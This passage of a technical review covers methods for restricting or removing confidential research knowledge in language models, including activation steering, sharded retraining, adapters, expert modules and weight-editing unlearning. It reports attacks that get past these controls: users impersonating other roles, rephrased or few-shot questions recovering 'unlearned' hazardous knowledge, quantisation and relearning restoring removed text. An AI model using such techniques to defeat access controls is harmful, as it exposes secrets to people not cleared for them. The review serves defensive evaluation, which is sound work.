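*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no training. For each permission class, the software averages the model's activations over a set of sample questions to get an "anchor". When a user asks a question, the software measures how far the activations are from the anchor of the user's class. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far, it refuses. In between,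 the software shifts the activations towards the user's anchor and slightly away from the anchors of forbidden classes.

If a single activation is 5, the permitted anchor is 2 and the forbidden anchor is 8, the paper's strengths (0.6 for the pull and 0.02 for the push) change the activation to 5 + 0.6 × (2 − 5) − 0.02 × (8 − 5) = 3.14. Zhang and colleagues set the lower threshold so that about 5% of legitimate questions exceed it, so the method sometimes interferes with legitimate use.

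The researchers tested three models on 11,000 artificial questions about a company with five departments. The violation score was between 0.005 and 0.009 with the control, compared with 0.025 to 0.047 without it. The score counts restricted terms in the answers and adjusts the count to a common scale, so it is not a leakage rate like PERMIT's, and a paraphrase that avoids those terms would not raise it. The score was low even without the control, and the paper describes no training on restricted documents, so the models may have had few secrets to disclose. When the researchers varied the strength of the pull, the score also moved between 0 and 0.020 without a clear pattern, so small differences are hard to interpret.

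Users who pretended to have another role got past the restrictions in 8.4% to 10.1% of attempts, compared with 28% to 31% for rules in the prompt and about 90% without any control. This is a large improvement, but a secret is still poorly protected if one attempt in ten or twelve succeeds.

### Flexibility against certainty

The argument for these methods is that all-or-nothing access wastes much of what a model can do. Sun and colleagues object that separate models or adapters for each role become unmanageable as the number of roles grows. With steering, an administrator could withdraw document 2 from Ben without retraining anything, just by changing the permission level that the system supplies with his questions. Ben would keep the model's help with document 1.

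However, PERMIT still needs a separately trained set of numbers for each combination of permissions, so ten independent projects could require up to 1,024 sets, including one for people with no clearance. Each set is tiny compared with a model, but someone has to prepare examples for it and test it. If nobody has prepared a set for Ben's new combination of permissions, the change to his access won't be immediate.

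Bhatt and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a control cannot enforce access rights if it works only most of the time. A user can try again, and if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 2.5% per attempt, it is 92%. Real attempts are not independent, and a lab can limit or monitor them, but an attacker learns from failures and an AI agent can ask hundreds of questions an hour. Even if 1,000 test answers reveal nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

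Sun and colleagues largely accept this. They claim no formal guarantee, and they present PERMIT as an addition to existing access controls. A lab could follow both papers by giving access only to people cleared for every training document, and then using steering to omit details that a task doesn't require. That would reduce accidental disclosure, for instance when a cleared researcher asks for a summary to show at a meeting.

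Steering is much weaker as a way to revoke access. Ben has read document 2 and knows which settings it contains, so he can ask for the exact numbers he has forgotten, whereas the attackers in the experiments used general tricks. The knowledge also stays in the weights, so anyone who can run the model without the steering software, such as an engineer who maintains it or a thief with a copy of the weights, faces no permission check.

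## Retraining without the documents, or removing a separable part

Permission checks and steering leave a model's knowledge in its weights. To remove it, a lab can retrain the model without the withdrawn documents, which is reliable but can be very expensive. Some researchers have therefore designed models in which each group of documents affects only one part, so a lab can retrain or delete that part and keep the rest.

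### What counts as exact removal

In the toy model with two weights, removal was exact only if it produced the weights that training on document B alone would have given. Real training involves chance, because the software shuffles the documents and parallel processors finish in a varying order, so two runs on the same documents give different weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore define removal in terms of probabilities. A method is exact if it is as likely to produce any given model as training without the documents would have been.

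Nobody can establish from the weights alone that a model was trained without particular documents. Models trained on different documents may have the same weights, and a difference in weights doesn't show that the documents differed. An auditor has to examine the training procedure, which requires the training code and a record of the documents used in each run.

In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) distinguish exact removal from certified removal, which guarantees only that the resulting model is statistically close to one retrained without the documents. They describe methods without any guarantee as heuristic, and most ways of editing a large model's weights after training are of this kind.

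Exact removal, like deletion from an index, removes particular documents and not every record of a fact. If the report on a failed run is removed, a correctly retrained model can still learn about the run from meeting minutes left in the training data.

### Where to restart training

Training cannot run backwards, because there is no efficient way to calculate how one document changed the weights of a large model. A lab can return to an earlier state only if it saved a copy, called a checkpoint. It has three possible starting points:

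| Restart from | What the lab must have kept | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The whole training set, the code and the settings | Always, at full cost |
| A checkpoint from before the documents entered | The checkpoint and everything the lab trained on afterwards | If the documents entered late |
| The original model, before fine-tuning | That model and the fine-tuning documents | If the original model never trained on the documents |

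Suppose the main training takes 100 days and fine-tuning takes two. If the lab used the documents only in fine-tuning, it can repeat that stage in two days. If it introduced them on day 80 of the main training, it can restart from a checkpoint saved just before then and finish in 22 days, including fine-tuning. If it mixed them in from the first day, it has no useful checkpoint and needs all 102 days. A lab that expects withdrawals should therefore train on restricted documents last.

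The lab must also redo any choices that depended on the documents. Engineers often try several training settings and keep the one that scores best on a set of test documents. If some of those test documents are later withdrawn, a different setting might score best, so exact removal requires repeating the comparison without them.

Retraining a model does not change the models already distilled from it. Distillation means training a new model, usually a smaller and cheaper one, on an existing model's answers. Suppose the old model learned from document 412 why a run failed, and the lab trained a small model on an answer that explained the failure. Searching the small model's list of training documents would miss the problem, because document 412 is not on it. For exact removal, the lab has to retrain the old model without the document, generate new answers with it and train the small model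 on those. It can do this only if it has recorded which models supplied training data for which others.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured a similar effect on a small scale. Over three rounds, their image classifier assigned labels to 44,000 unlabelled pictures and trained on those labels. Deleting some of the original data changed a few of these labels per round in one version of the classifier and hundreds in another. Each changed label could alter the next round, so the effect of the deletion spread through the classifier's own labels.

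### SISA: one model for each part of the data

Bourtoule and colleagues developed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) to reduce the amount of retraining. It works as follows:

1. Divide the documents at random into *S* groups, called shards, with each document in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without passing any information between the models.
3. Put each question to all the models and combine their answers, for example by majority vote.
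4. When someone withdraws a document, retrain only the model whose shard contained it.

With 10,000 documents in ten shards, one withdrawal means training on 999 documents instead of 9,999.

The saving shrinks when there are several withdrawals, because they usually fall in different shards. The chance that one random deletion misses a particular shard is 1 − 1/*S*, and the chance that *k* deletions all miss it is about (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*. The expected number of affected shards is therefore

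*S*(1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*)

With ten shards and ten deletions, the lab has to retrain 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5, shards on average. With 30 deletions the average is 9.6, which is almost all of them. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that the benefit of sharding disappears once there are about three times as many deletions as shards.

If the lab collects ten requests and handles them together, it retrains on about 6,500 documents. If it handles each request as it arrives, it retrains one shard of about 1,000 documents each time, or nearly 10,000 in total. Waiting saves computing power but leaves the documents in the earliest requests exposed for longer.

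Withdrawals of research secrets are rarely random. If each shard holds one project, a lab that withdraws a whole project can discard that shard's model without retraining anything. Bourtoule and colleagues tested a related idea by grouping data from people who were more likely to request deletion. On a set of house-number photographs, this reduced the expected amount of retraining, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%, partly because the shards had unequal sizes.

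The "sliced" part of the name refers to checkpoints within each shard. The software trains on the shard's first slice, saves a checkpoint, adds the second slice, saves again, and so on. After a deletion, training restarts from the last checkpoint made without the document. On average this makes retraining at most 1.5 times as fast. The gain is small because nearly every deletion requires repeating the last steps, which take the longest since each step trains on all the slices so far. A lab can do better by putting the documents it is most likely to withdraw in the last slice.

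Bourtoule and colleagues tested the full method with 20 shards of 50 slices each:

| Data | Deletions | Retraining speed-up | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 8 | 4.63 times | Less than 2 points |
| House-number photographs | 18 | 2.45 times | Less than 2 points |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 kinds of object) | 4 | 8.01 times | 16.7 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

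The large losses came from spreading the data too thinly. ImageNet has about 1.28 million pictures, so each of the 20 models was trained on only about 64 examples of each kind of object. The loss was much smaller when all the models started from one that already recognised objects. With ten shards, such models lost about four points when only the first guess counted, and less than one point when any of the first five guesses counted. This is closer to a lab's situation, since a lab would normally fine-tune copies of a general language model on the shards.

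These were all classification tasks, and *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still applies SISA to image classifiers. Answering research questions is harder to divide among models. Majority voting works when every model can answer, as in digit recognition. If only one project's reports explain why run 17 failed, nine of the ten models never trained on the explanation and can outvote the one that did. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) describes how researchers had to replace voting even for database tasks. They answered counting queries by adding up the models' results, which isn't possible with written explanations.

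A lab could instead train another small model to select which of the ten to use. Bourtoule and colleagues considered this, but it improved accuracy only modestly, and this model would need retraining whenever someone withdrew data it was trained on. In more recent designs, the component that chooses between the parts has the same weakness.

### An adapter for each project

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) keeps one general model unchanged and trains a separate adapter on each access group's documents. Suppose a layer of the model is a grid *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. Training leaves these 16.8 million numbers unchanged and adjusts the adapter's two smaller grids, *B* (4,096 rows by 64 columns) and *A* (64 rows by 4,096 columns), which together have about 3% as many numbers. The layer uses *W* + *BA* when the adapter is attached and the original *W* when it is removed.

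When an employee leaves a project, the system stops using that project's adapter to answer their questions. Nobody else loses access, and the employee keeps the adapters for other projects. Each adapter's users must still be allowed to read every document it was trained on. The lab can withdraw a whole project by deleting its adapter, or a single document by retraining the adapter without it. In the experiments, retraining one adapter took up to 80 times less compute than training on the whole collection.

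The researchers tested four general models, each with about seven billion weights, on pages from 21 websites, treating each website as an access group. They measured each model's perplexity when predicting the second half of a page from the first. A perplexity of 2 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely words, so a low value on a restricted page suggests memorisation.

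| Model | Access to the right adapter | No access to it | Before removing the pages | After removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 4.2 | 16.1 | 2.9 | 13.4 |
| Gemma | 3.1 | 68.0 | 1.7 | 25.8 |
| Llama 2 | 2.4 | 15.2 | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 28.2 | 1.4 | 15.4 |

Software selected the adapter for the first two columns of results, and the researchers specified it for the last two. The software chose correctly in only 69% to 81% of cases, which explains why perplexity was higher in the first column than in the third. The perplexity results show that the models could no longer predict the removed text closely, but they don't show whether the models could still answer questions about its content. The guarantee rests on the fact that the retrained adapter never trained on the removed pages. It doesn't cover the general model, which may have seen some of those pages in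 its original training because they came from public websites.

The software that selects adapters retains some information about each group's topics, because Fleshman and colleagues fitted it to sample texts from every group. After withdrawing a project, the lab also has to refit this software, which takes little compute.

A bigger problem is combining adapters, which a lab has to do if it wants to avoid a separate model for every combination of projects. When the researchers attached the two most likely adapters instead of one, perplexity rose from 4.2 to 14.4 for Falcon and from 3.1 to 588 for Gemma. For Falcon, this was almost as bad as having no access. The test favoured a single adapter because each page came from one website, so it does not show how two adapters would handle a question that involves two projects. A lab would still have to test this before relying on adapters for people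 who work on several projects.

### Detachable expert modules

Many language models contain a "mixture of experts". Each layer has several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router chooses which ones process each fragment of text. Labs normally train all the experts together, so documents from one project affect many of them.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, train the experts separately, starting from a model trained on public data. Each data owner copies the public expert and trains the copy on private data alongside the original, while all the public weights stay fixed. Because every new expert learns to work with the same public model, the experts can also work with one another when combined later.

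The router has one list of numbers for each expert, and the owner trains that list together with the expert. Removing a dataset means deleting its expert and that expert's list. The other experts were never trained on the dataset or alongside its expert, so the remaining model is the same as if the dataset had never been included.

The public model had seven billion weights and trained on a trillion tokens (word fragments). The full model added seven experts, each trained on 50 billion tokens, and had 37 billion weights, 20 billion of them active at a time. Over 31 tests, the public model averaged 42.4 and the full model averaged 52.4. When the researchers removed the expert trained on news, the model wrote worse news articles but did about as well on unrelated tasks.

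Keeping the experts separate lowers performance somewhat. In a smaller comparison with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A model trained on all the same data together scored 51.5, but its training used twice as much computing power. With equal computing power and half the data, a jointly trained model scored only 46.3. Running several experts at once also takes more computation. A version with three active experts needed 2.5 times as much for each answer as an ordinary seven-billion-weight model.

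While an expert is attached, users may be able to extract some of its training text. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 mathematical documents, gave each model the first 32 tokens of every document, and generated ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The rate was 1.6% for a model trained only on the mathematical data and 0.7% (about 70 documents) for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert. It was 0.1% for the public model, which had not trained on the documents, because some openings have an obvious continuation.

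An optional step that tunes the router can leave traces of a private dataset after its expert is removed. To improve the router, the researchers used a classifier trained on the private data to find public documents resembling each private dataset, then trained the router on those documents. The tuned router reflects what kind of material the private dataset contained. A lab can tune the router again after each withdrawal or skip the step. Skipping it lowered the average score only from 52.4 to 51.3.

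The method may not suit a single research project. Ten thousand reports of 30,000 characters each amount to roughly 75 million tokens, several hundred times fewer than each expert received in the experiments. A full expert trained on so few tokens might learn little, or might memorise them. An adapter is probably more practical at that size.

### Confining a topic to chosen weights

Adapters and separate experts require the lab to sort its documents correctly. If someone files a report on a secret project under general engineering, the report's content ends up in the wrong part of the model and stays there when the lab removes the part trained on that project. Gradient routing is a training method that tolerates some of these errors.

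*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to control which weights each document can change during training. In the toy model with two weights, document A raised both from 0.5 to 0.6. If the lab reserves the second weight for document A's topic, the software blocks the change to the first, and the weights become 0.5 and 0.6. To remove the topic after training, the lab deletes the reserved weights.

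The researchers tried this on a model with 700 million weights, using 20 words related to virology. Deleting the reserved weights damaged ordinary text at least as much as virology text, so they repaired the model with brief general training. They then trained it on two virology examples to see whether the knowledge would return. Its perplexity afterwards was still about 20% higher than before on virology text and 3% higher on ordinary text. The method had therefore removed some specialised knowledge, but the results depended heavily on settings such as the choice of words and the number of reserved weights.

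Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method, which they call selective gradient masking. It treats documents in three ways:

- A document known to concern the topic changes only the reserved weights.
- A document known to be unrelated trains the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the other weights learn to work without them.
- An unlabelled document trains the whole model in the normal way.

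During training, the reserved weights specialise in the topic. An unlabelled document on that topic then mostly changes those weights too, because they are already the most useful for predicting it.

The researchers measured how much still leaked into the other weights. They trained a 64-million-weight model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the topic to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. It stayed between 0.5% and 2% when they left up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. Among models with 8 million to 64 million weights, the larger ones leaked less.

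In a more realistic test, they removed biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general performance, the model predicted biology text worse than one trained without the biology articles. This can happen because articles on medicine or chemistry also contain biology, and the method diverted some of it into the reserved weights. The method needed about 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance. Recovering the knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million for a model treated with a standard unlearning method.

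This could help a research lab with meeting minutes that mention a failed run. But the method is not exact. The Spanish test left the equivalent of 965,000 tokens, and a learning rate or the idea behind a recipe can fit in one sentence, so low average leakage does not show that any particular secret is gone. The lab must also choose the topics before training, and with 20 projects it would need 20 reserved parts, which the experiments did not test.

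The method works well when a model loses its clearance because the lab wants to offer it to customers. A single training run produces both the complete model, which cleared researchers can keep using, and a copy without the reserved weights, which the lab could release.

### Deleting an entry from a model's memory

Another approach is to store what is specific to each training example outside the weights. *Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes an image classifier, MUNKEY, whose memory has one entry per training picture. Each entry contains a key, which is an embedding of the picture, and a learned list of numbers that helps to classify it. For a new picture, the software finds the entries with the most similar keys and gives their lists to the classifier along with the picture. To delete a training picture, the lab deletes its entry.

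The classifier could easily learn to rely on only the memory or only the picture, so the researchers hid one or the other at random during training. They also sometimes replaced a picture's own entry with its neighbours' entries, because a new picture has no entry of its own.

MUNKEY deleted data almost instantly, while other unlearning methods took between 23 seconds and 32 minutes on the two main datasets. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the researchers deleted a random 10% of the training pictures. MUNKEY then classified 92.6% of new pictures correctly, compared with 92.4% for the same design retrained without the deleted pictures.

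However, this isn't exact removal, because the classifier's shared weights were also trained on the deleted pictures. Laguna and colleagues state that their design encourages separation but does not formally guarantee it. After they deleted 2% of the skin photographs in one set, MUNKEY still classified 85.5% of the deleted ones correctly, compared with 81.4% for the retrained version. Results varied by two or three points between runs, so this is only weak evidence of a leak. When they tested the classifier without its memory, an attack for detecting training pictures did little better than guessing.

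A search index is also an external memory. If the language model is never trained on the indexed documents, deletion is cleaner than in MUNKEY because the model's weights never depended on them. But the model can use only the passages that a search finds, while MUNKEY's weights encode general patterns from all the examples. MUNKEY is a small image classifier, so its results don't show whether a language model could keep research findings in this kind of memory while learning general skills from them.

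### Networks with written weights

Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid the problem of entangled weights by calculating the weights with a formula instead of training them step by step. They call such networks "written". Their main example classifies pictures with 544 filters for edges and colours, which they designed by hand before using any data. The software reduces the filters' output to 1,024 numbers per picture, called features, and a formula then calculates each feature's weight for each category.

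The formula uses the data only through sums. With a single feature, it is

*w* = *B* / (*G* + λ)

where *B* is the sum of feature × correct answer over all examples, *G* is the sum of the squared features, and λ is a setting that keeps the weight from becoming too large. Suppose example 1 has feature 1 and answer 2, example 2 has feature 2 and answer 3, and λ is 1. Then *B* = 2 + 6 = 8 and *G* = 1 + 4 = 5, so *w* = 8/6, or about 1.33.

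To remove example 1, the lab subtracts its share from both sums, which leaves *B* = 6 and *G* = 4. The new weight is 6/5 = 1.2, the same value the formula gives for example 2 alone. Subtraction works here because each example's share of the sums doesn't depend on the other examples. It failed in the earlier toy model because each training step depended on the steps before it.

Choices between alternatives are harder to undo. The lab may have picked λ by comparing test results, or let the model label new pictures, and a deletion can change which value or label scores highest. The researchers calculate the most a deletion can change any score. If the highest score leads by more than that, the choice cannot change, so the software has to recheck only the close cases. In 2,400 deletion requests on three datasets, the result always matched full retraining, apart from rounding errors.

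When every weight came from the formula and hand-designed filters, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 49%, compared with 92.7% for an ordinary trained network in the same paper. Accuracy rose to 98% when the researchers replaced the filters with a large pretrained image model, but the guarantee then covered only data added afterwards, not that model's original training data. They tested no language models. In a research lab, the method could suit a tool that sorts reports by subject, using a public language model to produce the features, but it offers no way yet to build an assistant that writes answers.

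The software also has to store the features of many training examples for later rechecks, up to 1.14 gigabytes in the tests. These features are derived copies of the examples, so the lab must also delete the features of the withdrawn examples.

The paper warns that, with any exact method, an attacker who has both the old and the new model may be able to compare them and work out what was deleted. An attacker who has only the new model learns nothing about the deleted data beyond what a retrained model would reveal. In the tests, the comparison attack ranked a deleted record above one that had not been deleted in 89% to 98% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The attacker needs candidate records to test, and the researchers used models that had memorised a lot, which makes the attack easier. Even so, a lab that retrains a model after a withdrawal should also end access to the old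 version.

### Deleting the whole model

If a lab has kept no suitable checkpoint, cannot afford to retrain and has no separable part to remove, it can still delete the model. Regulators have ordered this. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever. The commission alleged that Everalbum had misled users about its use of face recognition and had kept their photographs after they deactivated their accounts. The order required Everalbum to delete certain photographs and face data, and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photographs.

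The case concerned deception, so the order did not find that removing the photographs' influence was technically impossible. It does show that a regulator may not be satisfied with deletion of the source data when a company has already trained models on it. A lab that deletes a model for similar reasons also has to find the model's checkpoints, its fine-tuned versions and any models distilled from it. If the lab kept the original public model, it can return to that model and supply the documents still in use through a search index.

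## Unlearning by editing the weights

If a model has no separable part that the lab can remove, and retraining costs too much, the lab can try to remove documents by changing the trained weights directly. Usually it trains the model briefly to make it less likely to reproduce the withdrawn documents. This can stop the model from revealing a secret in most ordinary answers, but the secret often stays in the weights, and someone who has the weights can recover it.

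Editing the weights changes the model for every user. It therefore works better when the model is no longer allowed to contain a secret than when an employee leaves a project, because the employee's colleagues still need the answers.

### The formal goal

A perfect edit would achieve exact removal, as if the lab had retrained the model without the withdrawn documents. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 187 works, define the goal with two tolerances, ε and ζ. For every set *S* of possible weights, an edit must satisfy

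Pr[edited weights in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[retrained weights in *S*] + ζ

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. If both tolerances are zero, this is exact removal. With ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.01, if retraining gives weights in *S* 20% of the time, the edit must do so between about 17% and 23% of the time.

The definition covers the model's weights as well as its answers. The survey calls forgetting "shallow" if it looks complete in the model's current state but disappears after small changes to the weights.

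The methods below offer no such guarantee, so researchers usually test a weaker goal. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes this goal as behaving similarly to a retrained model when asked about the withdrawn material.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal for a single fact. Suppose a report gives a learning rate that could have been 0.0003 or 0.0006. The fact is gone if the edited weights would have been equally likely under either value. In symbols, *I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0, where *Y* is the fact, θ is the trained weights, *U*(θ) is the edited weights, and *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

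A model retrained without the withdrawn document may still know the learning rate if another document gives it. This meets the first definition of unlearning but not the second, so a lab has to decide whether it wants to withdraw a document or a fact.

### The main methods

Most methods minimise a sum of two terms:

*L* = *L*_forget + α × *L*_retain

The first term penalises knowledge of the withdrawn documents (the "forget set"). The second penalises loss of knowledge of the documents that stay in use (the "retain set"), and α sets the balance between the two terms.

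**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training. It uses the negative of the usual error as *L*_forget, so each step makes the model worse at predicting the withdrawn text. In the earlier toy model, training on documents A and B ended with the weights at 0.5 and 0.4. For document A, the model outputs 0.9, which is 1.1 below the correct answer of 2. With a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent on A lowers both weights by 0.11. Each step increases the error by 20%, which makes the next step larger.

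After ten steps, the weights are about −2.36 and −2.46, and the model's output for document B is about −7.3 instead of 0.8. The weights never pass through (0.43, 0.36), the result of training on B alone.

**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) weakens the push as the model forgets. Its loss can be written as

*L*_forget = (2/β) × log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^β)

where *p* is the probability that the edited model gives to the withdrawn text, *p*₀ is the original model's probability, and β is a setting. With β = 1, the push is as strong as in gradient ascent at the start, when the two probabilities are equal. Once the text has become 100 times less likely, the push is only about 2% as strong.

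**Representation misdirection** (RMU) scrambles the model's activations. In the version that Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe, the loss has the form

‖*h*(forget) − *r*‖² + α × ‖*h*(retain) − *h*₀(retain)‖²

Here *h* is the edited model's activations at a chosen layer, *h*₀ is the original model's, and *r* is a random target. After the edit, later layers receive meaningless input on the withdrawn topic and nearly the same input as before on other topics.

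A simpler method is to train the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the withdrawn documents. Yoon and colleagues classify this as safety training because it teaches the model to refuse and is not meant to remove the knowledge.

### Protecting the documents that stay in use

Without the retained-data term, unlearning can destroy knowledge the model was meant to keep. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on MUSE, a set of unlearning tests based on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. The model scored 55.2 on questions about the retained news articles before unlearning and zero after gradient ascent or NPO alone. Training on retained articles at the same time raised the score to 34.2 for gradient ascent and 38.6 for NPO. The edits still did considerable damage, since a model retrained without the withdrawn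 articles scored 55.0.

The retained-data term works best when the withdrawn and retained documents have little in common, but research documents often overlap. A withdrawn report on a failed run may describe the same optimiser, dataset and evaluation as 20 reports that stay in use. If one of those 20 also mentions the failure, the first term trains the model to forget it while the retained-data term trains the model to remember it.

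Removing one subject can affect what a model knows about another, even when the two seem unrelated. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, looked for pairs of entities (such as people, brands or medical terms) that produce similar activations. They removed one entity of a pair and tested the model on the other. A separate language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for gradient ascent on general facts in Llama-3.1-8B.

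| Entities | Before | After unlearning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested for removal | 0.830 | 0.377 | 0.590 |
| Overlapping, never requested | 0.842 | 0.498 | 0.800 |
| Unrelated | 0.760 | 0.588 | 0.687 |

The overlapping entities lost nearly as much as the requested ones. Across all the settings, such requests lowered the score of the overlapping entities by an average of 0.331, compared with 0.052 for requests of the same size for randomly chosen entities. Li and colleagues warn that someone could request harmless-looking deletions to damage knowledge they have no right to remove.

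The repair was a further round of training meant to restore the overlapping entities while keeping the requested ones suppressed. It recovered most of the knowledge lost by accident, but it also brought back almost half of what the lab had meant to remove. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the repair brought back little of the knowledge targeted for removal, but unlearning had removed much less of it (from 0.828 to 0.670 with gradient ascent).

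Fixing the side effects of an edit can undo a withdrawal. If engineers at a research lab notice that the edited model has become worse at diagnosing failed runs and train it again on permitted reports, they should repeat the tests for the withdrawn reports.

### What staff can get by asking questions

How much an edit must achieve depends on what access people will have to the model. An employee who uses an assistant can only ask questions and read the answers. Someone who holds the weights, such as a customer who downloads the model or a thief, can also train it further and examine its activations. Testing an edited model only by asking it questions mainly shows what the employee could learn from it.

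A common benchmark, TOFU, has 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all of them, make it forget some authors, and compare it with a model that was never trained on those authors. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) explains that an edit passes if a statistical test finds no clear difference in how strongly the two models favor true answers over false ones. Passing is limited evidence of forgetting, because the test covers only the benchmark's own questions and could miss a small difference.

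The results of an unlearning test can depend on how the questions are asked. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and an older method on questions about hazardous subjects. They found that simply rephrasing the questions, or providing a few sample questions with answers, could raise accuracy on supposedly removed knowledge more than tenfold.

*ShadowBench* (2026) compares direct questions, which name the removed subject, with indirect ones. After NPO with a retained-data term, the overlap between Qwen3-8B's answers and the correct answers to direct questions fell from 0.311 to 0.112, but accuracy on the indirect questions fell only from 100% to 64.9%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same method lowered accuracy on the indirect questions to 35%, but accuracy on a general sanity check also fell, from 100% to 36.5%.

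*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for six methods, which tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model too much. In *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026), training a text-and-image model to answer "I don't know" protected best against recovery. Attacks succeeded in 8.8% of cases on average, but the model's average score for general ability fell to 35.1.

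These results matter for a former project member, who knows the subject and can ask about it indirectly. A colleague who has never heard of the failed run is less likely to ask the right question by accident. Unlearning is therefore better at preventing casual disclosure than at stopping a determined employee.

### Rounding the weights

Companies often quantise models, storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory. This can unintentionally undo unlearning.

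Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. With 4 bits, the software rounds every weight to a multiple of 0.1. If unlearning changed a weight from 0.32 to 0.29, both values round to 0.3 and the edit disappears. With 8 bits, the steps are 0.00625 wide, so the two values stay distinct. Methods that try to preserve a model's abilities make small changes, which rounding is especially likely to erase.

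In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that models edited with a retained-data term kept an average of 21% of the withdrawn knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. The next table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the Harry Potter books matched the original text, with 100 being a perfect match.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
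| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | Not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent + training on retained text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent + staying close to the original model's predictions on retained text | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO + training on retained text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

At full precision, NPO appeared to work better than retraining. After 4-bit rounding, the NPO model reproduced the books almost as well as the original model did at that precision.

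Researchers have made progress on this problem. Zhang and colleagues found that larger changes to a few selected parts of the model survived rounding, although in one combination a truthfulness score fell from 35.1 to 0.2. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that accounting for rounding during the edit makes forgetting much more durable while keeping the model similarly useful. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the score for reproducing withdrawn text after 4-bit rounding was only 5.8 for the news articles and 0.9 for the books.

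Rounding matters even if nobody outside the lab gets the weights, because the lab may round them before staff use the model. The lab should therefore test the version it runs.

### Relearning after more training

Further training can also bring knowledge back. Deeb and Roger tested this in 2024, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of separate historical events, so any improvement on the facts left out of retraining had to come from knowledge still in the weights.

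After extra training, the edited models' accuracy on facts from the original training returned to at least 88% of what the unedited model reached with the same extra training. This held for gradient ascent with a retained-data term, RMU and training on wrong answers. Some of that accuracy would have come from guessing, because the questions were multiple choice. But in one series of tests with RMU, most of the facts returned even after an edit strong enough to cut accuracy on retained material to 25%.

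In the same year, Doshi and Stickland found that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore a model's earlier performance. Yoon and colleagues have since examined which harmless data have this effect. They used a Llama-2-7b model trained on TOFU and made it forget ten of the 200 authors. They then trained it on one of two harmless sets and asked for the forgotten authors' full names:

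- One set covered the same authors but asked other questions, such as where they were born.
- The other asked for full names in the same style, but only those of authors the model was allowed to remember.

In one comparison, training on the set about the same authors brought back none of the names. Training on the set with the same style of question brought back 20% of the names after 11 steps, 80% after 23, and 70% by the end. These percentages are coarse because the test involved so few authors. A model that had never learned about the forgotten authors produced none of their names after the same training, so the names did not come from the harmless data.

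According to the researchers, this happened because unlearning mostly made the model avoid phrases that TOFU's answers repeat, such as "The full name of the author is". Once later training restored the phrase, the model produced the name as well. Models trained to refuse were even more vulnerable, recovering almost all the names within a few training steps.

Research reports also follow templates. If a lab removes a report on one failed run from a model's weights and later fine-tunes the model on new reports with the same headings, the withdrawn result may return. This can happen without an attack, so relearning is a risk for internal use as well as for a stolen model.

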